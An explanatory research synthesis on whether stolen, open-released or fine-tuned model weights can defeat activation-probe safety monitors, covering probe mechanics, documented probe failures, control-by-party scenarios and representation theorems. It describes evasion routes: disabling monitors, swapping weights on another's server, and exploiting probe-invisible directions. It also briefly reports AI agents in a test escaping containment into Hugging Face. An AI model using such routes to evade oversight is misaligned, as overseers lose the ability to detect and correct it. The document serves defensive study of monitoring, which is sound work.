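# Can stolen or fine-tuned model weights be altered to blind internal safety monitors?

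## What does an internal monitor read?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses some of the intermediate numbers a large language model computes while processing a request to assess whether the request or the answer is harmful, or whether the model is deceiving its user. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run such monitors on models that the public uses. Developers fit each monitor to one model, which becomes a problem once other people obtain or alter that model. A thief may copy it, a company may publish it for anyone to download, or a customer may train it further on private data. The model's intermediate numbers can then drift away from those the developer fitted the monitor to, by accident or because someone intends it.

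### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in a file and stay the same from one request to the next, and anyone with a copy can run and change the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and a particular input. They exist only while the computation runs, but anyone with the weights can reproduce them by running the model on the same input.

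The computation goes roughly like this. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, a critical study of probes, write the step for one token at layer *l* essentially as

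*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where *h*ₗ is the token's vector after layer *l*, Attnₗ is the output of the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLPₗ is the output of a small neural network inside the layer. Since layers add to this running sum and never replace it, researchers call it the residual stream. Most probes read there. Thanks to attention, the vector at the last token of a prompt carries information about the whole prompt, so a classifier can look in one place and still learn something about all of the text.

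### Fitting a probe

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes an activation vector *x*, multiplies each number in it by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the input. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A request with activation (1.2, 0.3) would score 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, and one with activation (0.4, 0.9) would score −0.6. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the first request but not the second. The vector *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input's activation lies.

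In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) credit the linear probe to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 to find out what information a network holds at each layer. Kramár's team at Google DeepMind wanted a monitor that would catch requests for help with cyberattacks sent to the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

The designers of an internal monitor first choose which layers it reads. The Google team used the layer halfway through the model. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Their probe let more attacks through when it used fewer layers.

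Next, the developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model and records the activations. Google's training set was small for the field, with 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attack requests. A standard function converts each score into a probability *p* that the text is harmful. The penalty is −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, so a confident wrong answer is penalised heavily. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the total penalty, while the model's own weights stay the same. The result is a very small set of numbers that the developer can store separately from the model, so copying the model's weights need not copy the monitor.

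A text has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the developer also needs a rule for combining their scores. The obvious rule is to average over the whole text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, instead used the highest point of a moving average in which each new token's score counts for half. The later Anthropic probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. During training, its developers averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not get a whole exchange flagged. They also weighted the penalty towards the highest-scoring tokens, so that the probe would not learn to treat harmless openings as dangerous when the exchange later turned harmful.

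The last step is to set the threshold, which involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on separate data. Because real attacks are very rare, they weighted a given rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the same rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the same rate of false alarms on innocent questions about cybersecurity.

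### Counting mistakes

Because harmful requests are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low. The true positive rate of a monitor is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A developer who blocked every flagged request would block about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

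Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it does not depend on a threshold, but it can make a monitor look much better than it is. For example, a monitor might score 1% of harmless requests above every harmful request and the rest below every harmful one. Its AUC would be 0.99, but at any threshold that kept false positives under 1%, it would catch no harmful requests. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues, in the earlier cost study, used a version of the measure that gives more weight to low false positive rates, from 0.1% to 10%. Where both are available, a true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate should therefore carry more weight than an AUC from a research paper.

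### Why developers use probes, and where

The alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation, which works well but costs money on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this type, reports that the separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A probe avoids most of this cost because it reads activations that the monitored model has already computed to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with four billion weights needs about 8 billion. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models used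 as monitors, with comparable accuracy.

Probes are somewhat worse than the best text classifiers when used alone. In the earlier Anthropic study, the linear probes matched a dedicated classifier about 2% of the size of the monitored model, and a classifier a quarter of the model's size did better. The Google team selected a more elaborate probe, which passes activations through a small neural network and picks out the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. Its weighted error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same texts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both companies therefore chose a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and a language model rechecks the uncertain cases. When the Google team passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell below what either achieved alone, though the error bars were wide.

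Google has since put probes against cyber misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran its cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, scoring live requests without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would be refused in normal operation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

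The system also held up under attack. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. One reason, according to Cunningham and colleagues in the same paper, is that the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores helps more than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

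This design is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes flagged traffic to a separate language model, which weighs the probe's result alongside its own assessment. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, has the same weights as Fable 5.1, with some safeguards relaxed.

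### Failures on an unchanged model

Probes make many mistakes even on the model their developers fitted them to. Evidence that altered weights have blinded a monitor must therefore show that it performs worse on the altered model than on the original.

If a harmful request sits inside several hundred thousand tokens of harmless code, it barely changes an average taken over all the tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short texts and then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They also tested the probes on jailbreaks, which are known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and on attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story.

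| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Selected Google probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

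The two linear probes differ only in how they combine scores, yet one misses nearly every long attack, while the other catches nearly all of them but raises many false alarms. These figures may slightly understate how well linear probes can work, since the team had tuned its training set-up for larger probes, and on other datasets its linear probe did much worse than earlier researchers' simple logistic regression. But even the selected probe misses 42.5% of the rewritten attacks when Google's weights are unaltered, so a similar miss rate on a stolen or fine-tuned copy would not be evidence that the copying or tuning had affected the probe.

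#### Trigger words and phrasing

A probe learns whatever most easily separates the two sets of examples it is trained on, which may not be harm. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from other collections. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but caught 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in two others.

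To find out what the classifiers had learned, the team replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When the team reworded the same sentences, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). A simple statistical method that counts words and short phrases, with no access to activations, did almost as well as the classifiers on the original test.

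Three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. So the information needed to identify harmful prompts was somewhere in their computation, but the probes relied on a simpler cue.

Wang and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that this weakness is inherent in probing. Other layers and other types of classifier gave much the same result, but all their probes learned from narrow data, at most 500 prompts from each collection, in which harmful prompts were also phrased differently from harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and report robust performance on varied real-world data. The Anthropic team tested its probe on attacks by people whose attempts were not in the training data, and about 1.4% got through. But that probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text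 classifiers did, as one would expect if it still relied partly on vocabulary. Broad training data seems to reduce the problem a good deal without removing it.

#### The situation and the coming action

Developers would also like a monitor to warn them before a model does something harmful. This is harder than recognising a harmful request, and the two are easy to confuse in an experiment because dangerous actions tend to follow from dangerous-looking situations. Fomin, David and LeVi tried to separate them in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They started answers for Llama 3.1 8B with unsafe text and read the activations at the last token of that text. A probe identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always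 guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area gave no improvement on another in five of six pairings.

Their test on a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights is more relevant to altered models. They found a direction in the activations that separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000. When they used the same direction as an alarm, its signal stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the model went on with an unsafe answer. A probe can therefore distinguish a fine-tuned model from the original without being useful for predicting when the fine-tuned model will misbehave.

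#### Misalignment without inner conflict

Probes for deception usually rely on some trace of conflict between what a deceptive model represents as true or acceptable and what it outputs. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tests what happens without that conflict. The experiment compared two small models that gave the same hostile reply to questions about losing weight, but only the second added reasoning that presented hostility as a way of protecting the user. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for harmful intent flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21%.

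These numbers are weak evidence, however, because the same probe flagged the original model, which was not hostile, 33% of the time in those layers and up to 83% in others. With so many false positives, we can infer little from the second model's low figure about how a usable monitor would perform. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict misbehaviour whose trigger is as complex as a cryptographic function, but it is an open question whether trained models ever come near that complexity. Conceptually, though, a detector of inner conflict still has nothing to detect in a model that pursues a bad aim consistently, including one nobody has altered since its release.

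### How weights change

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, gradually adjusting its weights so that its outputs fit the new examples better. Companies do this to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and customers do it to adapt an assistant to their own work. Fine-tuning does not fix the weaknesses above. Wang and colleagues fitted probes to both the raw and the assistant versions of three models, and accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts was similarly poor for both, between 33% and 47%.

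LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains a small addition, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, LoRA trains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Whoever trains the addition can distribute it as a small separate file or merge it permanently into the weights.

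Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, at lower precision to save memory and time, without introducing a new training aim. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the conversion rounds every weight to one of a few levels. This produces billions of small rounding errors.

All of these can change the activation that a given text produces. If *x* becomes *x* + Δ, the score of an old linear probe changes by *w*·Δ, so a monitor can lose accuracy after an update even though the model still behaves well. In the two-number example above, the flagged request scored 1.6 under *w* = (2, −1). Changing its activation by (−0.7, 0.5) lowers the score to −0.3, and the probe no longer flags it. A change of (1, 2) is more than twice as large but leaves the score at 1.6, because *w*·Δ is zero.

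## Who can run the monitor once others hold or change the weights?

The software that runs a probe is separate from the model's weights. It reads the activations, applies the probe's coefficients and blocks requests that score too high. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines can leave this software out. The model works as before, and because no probe score is computed, the thief has no need to alter the weights to lower it.

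Anyone who runs a model, including its developer, can make the same choice, and switching off a classifier doesn't require changing the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers tested how well agents built on two of the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. According to a commentary in Lawfare, they turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the agents, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models.

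### Five cases

Altering weights to get past a monitor therefore makes sense only when one party can change the weights and another runs the monitor. Changing the weights can also damage a monitor by accident, but only if someone is running one.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Who runs the monitor | Could altering the weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief runs a stolen copy on private hardware | The developer and the thief | Nobody, unless the thief wants one | Not for escaping the developer's monitor, which is absent |
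| Someone downloads an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | The downloader or a hosting company, if they choose to | Only if somebody monitors that copy |
| A customer fine-tunes a model that the provider hosts | The provider | The provider | Yes, because the customer's data changes the activations that the provider's probe reads |
| An intruder or insider puts altered weights on a server whose owner still monitors | The owner, perhaps without knowing of the change | The owner | Yes, by accident or on purpose |
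| A developer hands weights to an outside auditor | The developer and the auditor | The auditor | Yes, if the developer altered them beforehand |

A thief might still want a monitor. A government that used a stolen model on its own networks would have as much interest as the developer in noticing when the model deceived its users. Fitting a probe also takes little compute. The probe could lose accuracy if the thief then fine-tuned the model, as any probe could, but that would affect the thief rather than the developer. The developer's main loss is that its own monitor does not run on the stolen copy. Attackers may also be able to use the copy to study how to evade the monitor on the original service.

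A developer that publishes its weights puts itself in almost the same position by choice. It can publish a probe along with the model but cannot make anyone use it, and people who want help with an attack will not. Many other users have a reason to monitor. A company that builds a customer service assistant on a downloaded model may want to catch abuse, and it can fit its own probe because it has the weights, as Wang and colleagues did for seven open-weight models. It matters to such a company whether it downloaded the original model or a version that somebody else has fine-tuned or quantised.

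The largest open-weight models are also hard to run privately. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro with about 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at 4 bits per weight, the file would take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. People without a suitable cluster have to rent access from a company that has one, and that company can monitor what they do.

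If an intruder can replace the weights on someone else's server and can also reach the monitoring software, switching the monitor off is simpler than altering the model. Altering the weights makes more sense when the monitor runs on a separate system, or when its owner would notice that it had stopped. An owner can also install altered weights unknowingly, by downloading them from a source that has tampered with them. Whether the intruder or the owner installs the altered weights, the monitor keeps producing scores, and the owner may take low scores to mean that nothing is wrong.

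In the remaining two cases, two parties also divide control. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model supplies the training data, while the provider keeps the weights and the probe. An auditor can run any monitor on the weights it receives, but it may have no earlier version to compare them with, and the party being audited chose which weights to send.

### Which controls survive a hostile operator

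In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asks who can defeat a much wider range of controls. The study covers twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use rather than in training. Six collect evidence, such as the number of tokens in a request and the account that sent it. Seven help verify evidence, for example by proving which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, for example by filtering outputs or suspending a customer. Ansari compared each mechanism with the documentation of four suppliers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) as of May 2026, and found that fifteen of the twenty rely on technology already in commercial use.

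A mechanism in commercial use can still fail against an adversary it was not designed for. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism against four kinds of adversary: the developer of the model, the deployer who runs it, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Each adversary could have low, medium or high capability, with states in the highest group. The resulting matrix has 240 ratings, each adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. Ansari chose the more cautious rating when unsure between two.

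The controls work best against ordinary users. Of the twenty, thirteen are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user and three against a high-capability user. Against a state-level deployer, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. This is because such a deployer, like a thief, runs the model on its own machines, outside the platform that counts tokens, filters outputs and suspends accounts.

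Three mechanisms get a partial rating against the state-level deployer: secure hardware that can prove which model it ran, cryptographic signatures on the actions an AI agent takes, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. They probably offer even less against a thief with private hardware. A signature lets other people confirm where an output came from, but this doesn't hinder a thief who uses the output privately. Ansari credits request limits on the grounds that a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a state with enough data centres of its own would not have to.

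#### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model but leave those on the platform in place. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from its weights, so someone who controls the weights can train it away. Restrictions in the surrounding software, such as a list of tools an agent may use, can survive unless the fine-tuner controls that software too. The fine-tuner would have to control the platform itself to remove a separate moderation classifier, limits on each account or the provider's power to suspend a customer.

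The ratings for fine-tuners look more pessimistic than this. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against fine-tuners of medium and high capability, because the matrix scores each mechanism as a whole and gives no credit for parts outside the model. The main evidence is an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safety training. That experiment concerns the model's own behavior, so it does not show that a separate classifier would stop working. Ansari accepts that giving credit for external controls would raise some of these ratings.

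An activation monitor does not fit neatly into either group. The provider holds the probe and decides when it runs, so a customer cannot delete it by fine-tuning the model, but fine-tuning does change the weights that produce the probe's input. A classifier that reads only text is less exposed, because plain-language instructions for making a weapon are much the same whichever model wrote them. When the matrix lists a platform control as persisting, that guarantees only that the provider can still run its probe. The matrix does not show whether the probe still works.

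Ansari says little about probes. The study treats activation monitoring as a research-stage variant of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because none of the four suppliers offers activation monitoring to customers through an API, the interface outside software uses to access a model. Google and Anthropic do run probes in their own services, where customers cannot see them. The study rates reading written reasoning as inadequate against a medium-capability fine-tuner, partly because such a person can train the model to reason less legibly. That argument is about text, so it would be a mistake to apply the rating to probes.

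The matrix also largely leaves out two of the five cases. One is the auditor's, where the adversary is a hostile developer, and 45 of the 60 ratings against that adversary are "not applicable". The other is an intruder who swaps the weights on somebody else's server, which none of the four roles describes.

Ansari sees more promise against fine-tuners in mechanisms that identify which model is running or test what it can do, since these might reveal that a model has been altered. Reports of capability tests are rated adequate against fine-tuners at all three levels. Ansari calls this rating too generous, because a capable adversary could skip the test, submit a different model or publish only the favourable results.

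#### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty ratings of commercial readiness without seeing the originals, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the two raters scored 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few items, one changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody repeated the adversary ratings, the ones that matter here. Ansari also searched the suppliers' documents for keywords rather than reading them in full.

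So the exact counts, such as seventeen of twenty, are weak evidence. The conclusion about private hardware is much more reliable, because it hardly depends on the ratings. A provider's software cannot filter or log requests that never reach the provider's machines. The same is true of open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, for which Ansari looks to other measures, such as controls on the chips.

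### What others already hold

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A theft could still have happened, since a careful thief would try to leave no trace and a victim might prefer to keep quiet.

Criminals have broken into companies that handle AI models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a criminal group took billing information and credentials that give people or programs access to accounts. In the second, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program on them. The company said they obtained datasets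 and "other AI-related data". It did not mention model weights, and there is no sign that the intruders altered any. Still, running unauthorised programs on an AI company's machines is roughly the kind of access someone would need to replace a model there.

The most prominent study of preventing weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It examines how to protect weights from a range of attackers, and warns that if AI advanced rapidly over the following few years, adequate security would require immediate investment. The attackers best able to steal well-guarded weights are probably also the best able to run them on private hardware, where the developer's monitors are of no use.

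#### Open release

For most purposes nobody needs to steal weights, because models only a few months behind the best are free to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that combines scores on many tests. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

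| Model on 3 December 2026 | Index score | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | 323 | 177 |

Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An analysis from earlier in the year, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Public tests may therefore overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. On any of these estimates, people can already run an unmonitored model about as capable as the best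 closed models of a year ago.

#### Distillation

News reports about Chinese companies "stealing" American AI mostly concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI described the practice in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. They accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

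The companies obtained only text in this way. A model trained on Claude's answers can pick up some of Claude's abilities, but it has its own weights. The agencies say, for instance, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model from which it then developed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if that is right, Kimi K3.1 Pro is not an altered copy of Claude. Anthropic's probes have coefficients for Claude's activations, and there is no reason to expect the same directions to represent the same things in a model that another company built.

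The American companies' monitors could still run during the distillation, because the requests went to models run by those companies or their cloud partners. But the agencies list law and software engineering among the abilities the Chinese companies were after, and a probe for dangerous requests has little to detect in a legal question or a programming task. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious prompts and unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

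The developer of a distilled model decides which safeguards it has. A White House memo of April 2026 warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An activation monitor on the original model is left behind rather than stripped away, because it was never part of the text that the new model learned from.

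## Can models that behave alike differ inside?

Two models can give the same answers while arranging information differently in their activations, and a probe fitted to one can then fail on the other. In the earlier two-number example, the probe with *w* = (2, −1) scored one request, (1.2, 0.3), at 1.6 and another, (0.4, 0.9), at −0.6. Suppose that only the first request is harmful, and that a second model swaps the two numbers but adjusts all its later steps to match, so its answers are the same as the first model's. Its activations for the two requests are (0.3, 1.2) and (0.9, 0.4), which the old probe scores at −1.1 and 0.9, so it misses the harmful request and flags the harmless one. A probe with *w* = (−1, 2) would restore the original scores of 1.6 and −0.6.

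### Identical outputs and the final layer

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that at a model's last layer, differences of roughly this kind are the only ones possible. A language model ends with a linear step called the readout. Write *h*(*x*) for the final activation on input *x*, a list of *d* numbers. The readout matrix Λ has one row of *d* coefficients for each token in the vocabulary, and Λ*h*(*x*) gives every token a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability of coming next. Now take a second model with the same *d*, final activations *h*\*(*x*) and readout Λ\*, and suppose that the scores agree on every input:

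Λ\**h*\*(*x*) = Λ*h*(*x*)

The theorem has two further conditions. The first model's activations must span all *d* dimensions, and both readout matrices must have rank *d*, which means that any change in the final activation changes some score. There is then exactly one invertible matrix *G* such that, for every input,

*h*\*(*x*) = *G* *h*(*x*)

The proof uses *d* tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. The conditions imply that the same tokens' rows in Λ\* are independent too. If *M* and *M*\* are the square matrices made of those rows, then *M*\**h*\*(*x*) = *M* *h*(*x*), so *G* = (*M*\*)⁻¹*M* for every input. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift, which makes the map between them affine. A similar result holds when the models agree only on probabilities.

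The conditions are mild for language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens but only thousands of numbers in each activation, so its rows can easily span the space. The mathematics predates its use for probes. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a version for a broad family of models. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, note that such results require both models to have the same *d*.

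For probes, the theorem has a reassuring consequence. Call the map from the first model's activations to the second's *g*, and the old probe *f*. The probe

*f*′ = *f*∘*g*⁻¹

first undoes the map and then applies the old probe. It gives every input the score it had on the first model, so its true and false positive rates are the same too. If *f* is linear, so is *f*′. But this guarantee is for *f*′, and somebody has to work out *g* to obtain it. A frozen probe, meaning *f* applied unchanged to the second model, may do well if *G* happens to be close to the identity, and may do no better than chance if it is not.

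Some types of probe have no counterpart of the same form in a model with different internal coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe that used activation values and their products, then changed the coordinates in 20 random ways. When they rewrote the full probe for the new coordinates, it reproduced its old scores almost to the limit of computer precision, but a version restricted to 50 selected terms did far worse than a constant guess. A probe that reads only a few hand-picked activation values is also tied to one model's coordinates.

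### Directions a probe cannot see

A linear probe's score depends on one direction in the model's *d*-dimensional activations, so changes along the *d* − 1 directions perpendicular to it don't affect the score. Lee and Kondor call a direction probe-invisible if moving along it doesn't change the score of any probe in a given set. The probe-visible part of an activation is what remains when those directions are removed. One of their sets has 11 probes on a model with 3,584-dimensional activations, so at least 3,573 dimensions are invisible to all 11 probes.

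An update can therefore change a model a great deal without reducing the monitor's accuracy, so steady scores are poor evidence that the model has stayed the same. If a harmful request leaves a trace only in directions the probe doesn't measure, the probe will miss it.

A second theorem in the paper concerns only the visible part. If a set of probes on one model and a set on another produce the same family of scores on the same inputs, an invertible linear map connects the two visible parts. This holds at any layer, even if the activations have different lengths and the models give different answers. However, the theorem assumes that the second model has matching linear probes, and someone who wants to move a monitor needs to find out whether it does.

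### Where the guarantee stops

The equal-output theorem covers only the final layer, but Google's and Anthropic's monitors read earlier ones. The proof requires a single linear step between the layer and the output, and a middle layer is separated from the output by many nonlinear steps. Lee and Kondor leave the middle layers as an open question. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also warn against using last-layer theorems to justify claims about earlier layers.

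Models that behave alike may have more freedom to differ there. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that small two-layer networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers an explanation. Two models doing the same task must both keep the information relevant to it, but they can differ in what else they discard. A second model's middle layer might therefore lack the information an old probe used, provided the model's answers don't depend on it. But Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to random noise in their weights have much less of this freedom.

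The outputs must also be equal or nearly equal, and what near-equality implies about the activations depends heavily on how one measures it. Lee and Kondor show that if the mean squared difference between the two models' scores is at most ε², some linear map matches the activations with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ measures how strongly the scores respond to the activation direction that affects them least. But researchers often compare models by KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability. If one model gives an unlikely word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference barely affects the KL divergence and no reader would notice it. But the word's score relative to the likely words differs by about 6.9 between the models, which can reflect a large difference in the activations.

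Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map relates their final activations. In one pair they constructed, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while a standard measure of linear similarity, on which 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.001.

This can happen in training too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained image models to recognise 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then distilled each model into new ones, using either its probabilities or its raw scores for the classes, and fitted fresh linear probes for the attributes.

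| Model | Correct bird class | Attribute recovered by a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 92% |
| Distilled by KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Distilled by absolute difference in scores | 92% | 75% |
| Distilled by squared difference in scores | 92% | 72% |

Random guessing would recover about 3% of the attributes, so the model distilled by KL divergence had lost nearly all linearly readable information about them, while naming the birds slightly better than the original. These were image models with only ten numbers in their final activations, so I would not use this result to estimate a failure rate for language models. The KL-trained models also ended up further from the original in KL divergence than the others, so they were worse copies by the measure they were trained on. In the 2025 study, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations, which is mildly encouraging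 for large models. Even so, equal scores on a behavioural test do not guarantee that an old probe, or even a new linear one, will work.

The theorem does not apply when behaviour has changed. That excludes most fine-tuned models, since people usually fine-tune a model to change what it does.

### Three outcomes for an old probe

When somebody applies an old linear probe to a changed model, there are three possibilities for the property it was meant to detect.

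| The property in the changed model | Frozen probe | Newly fitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable in the old direction | Works, though it may need a new threshold | Works |
| Linearly readable in a new direction | Loses accuracy | Works |
| Not linearly readable | Fails | Fails |

If the equal-output theorem applies, a property that was linearly readable at the final layer must remain linearly readable there, though possibly in a different direction. The attributes in the bird experiment became almost unreadable to linear probes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those models' outputs were similar but not equal.

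A property that no linear probe can read may still be present in another form. Lee and Kondor embedded two yes/no features in lists of 64 numbers and asked probes whether the features agreed. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers, which cannot separate "both yes" and "both no" from the two mixed cases, and theirs was right 50.1% of the time, which is chance. A probe that could also use products of the numbers was right every time. A similar problem can arise in monitoring. A model makes a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so a monitor for such mistakes has to combine whether the request is harmful with whether the model refused.

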